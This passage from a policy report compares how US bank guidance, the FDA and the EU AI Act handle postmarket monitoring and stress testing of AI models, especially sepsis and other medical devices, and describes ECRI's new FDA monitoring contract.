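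The Federal Reserve applies the same scenarios, assumptions and models to every bank, so differences in the results come from differences in the banks' data, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. In the causal tests described so far, researchers chose their own graph, mechanism and performance limit, so a breaking point of 35% from one company could not be compared with 20% from another. A health regulator could publish a common scenario for all sepsis models, such as a threefold rise in fever among patients without sepsis. This would also stop developers from choosing only scenarios their models can pass. However, every hospital would then miss any risk the regulator left out.

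### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

American rules for medical AI focus more on approval than on what happens afterwards. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already in use. But according to Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, the agency considers this authority limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

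In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The guidance was still not final in October 2026, when the agency listed it among its priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so even a final version would not by itself require manufacturers to monitor for drift or run stress tests.

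Incident reports contain little information about causes. The reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and current patients. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists research projects on data drift, unfamiliar inputs and evaluation across several sites, but none of these projects imposes requirements on manufacturers.

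The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a more general duty. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that score people's creditworthiness, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. It does not prescribe scenario tests or a method for finding the cause of a decline. Article 73 requires providers to investigate serious incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so providers may not yet have to meet every duty in the Act.

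| | Monitoring in use | Scenario tests | Finding causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 (replaced) | Expected | Expected | Expected when outcomes miss the forecast |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FDA order under Section 522 | Required if ordered | Not the purpose | Depends on the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

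None of the four calls for a test in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

### A shared monitoring programme for hospitals

On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), an American healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), participating hospitals will form an advisory group, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from the devices. The results will appear in public dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be available soon. The contract will provide new evidence, but it creates no new enforcement powers.

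ECRI also runs a network through which clinicians can report errors involving AI. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. Staff could report a problem like Michigan's spurious alerts, which they could see, but they are less likely to report cases that both they and the model miss.

A hospital also has to be able to act on a warning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Michigan already had a committee that could switch off its sepsis alert. A hospital without one might have debated whether to do so while the alerts continued.

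Twelve months of data will limit what the programme can establish about causes. Each calendar month occurs only once, so a January decline at a single hospital could be due to winter illnesses or a lasting change. Comparing hospitals would help narrow down the cause. If a device gets worse everywhere in the same month, the cause could plausibly be a software update or a new virus. If it gets worse at only one hospital, investigators should start with that hospital's patients, equipment and data feed. They will need records of when each of these changed, because accuracy figures alone would not show this.
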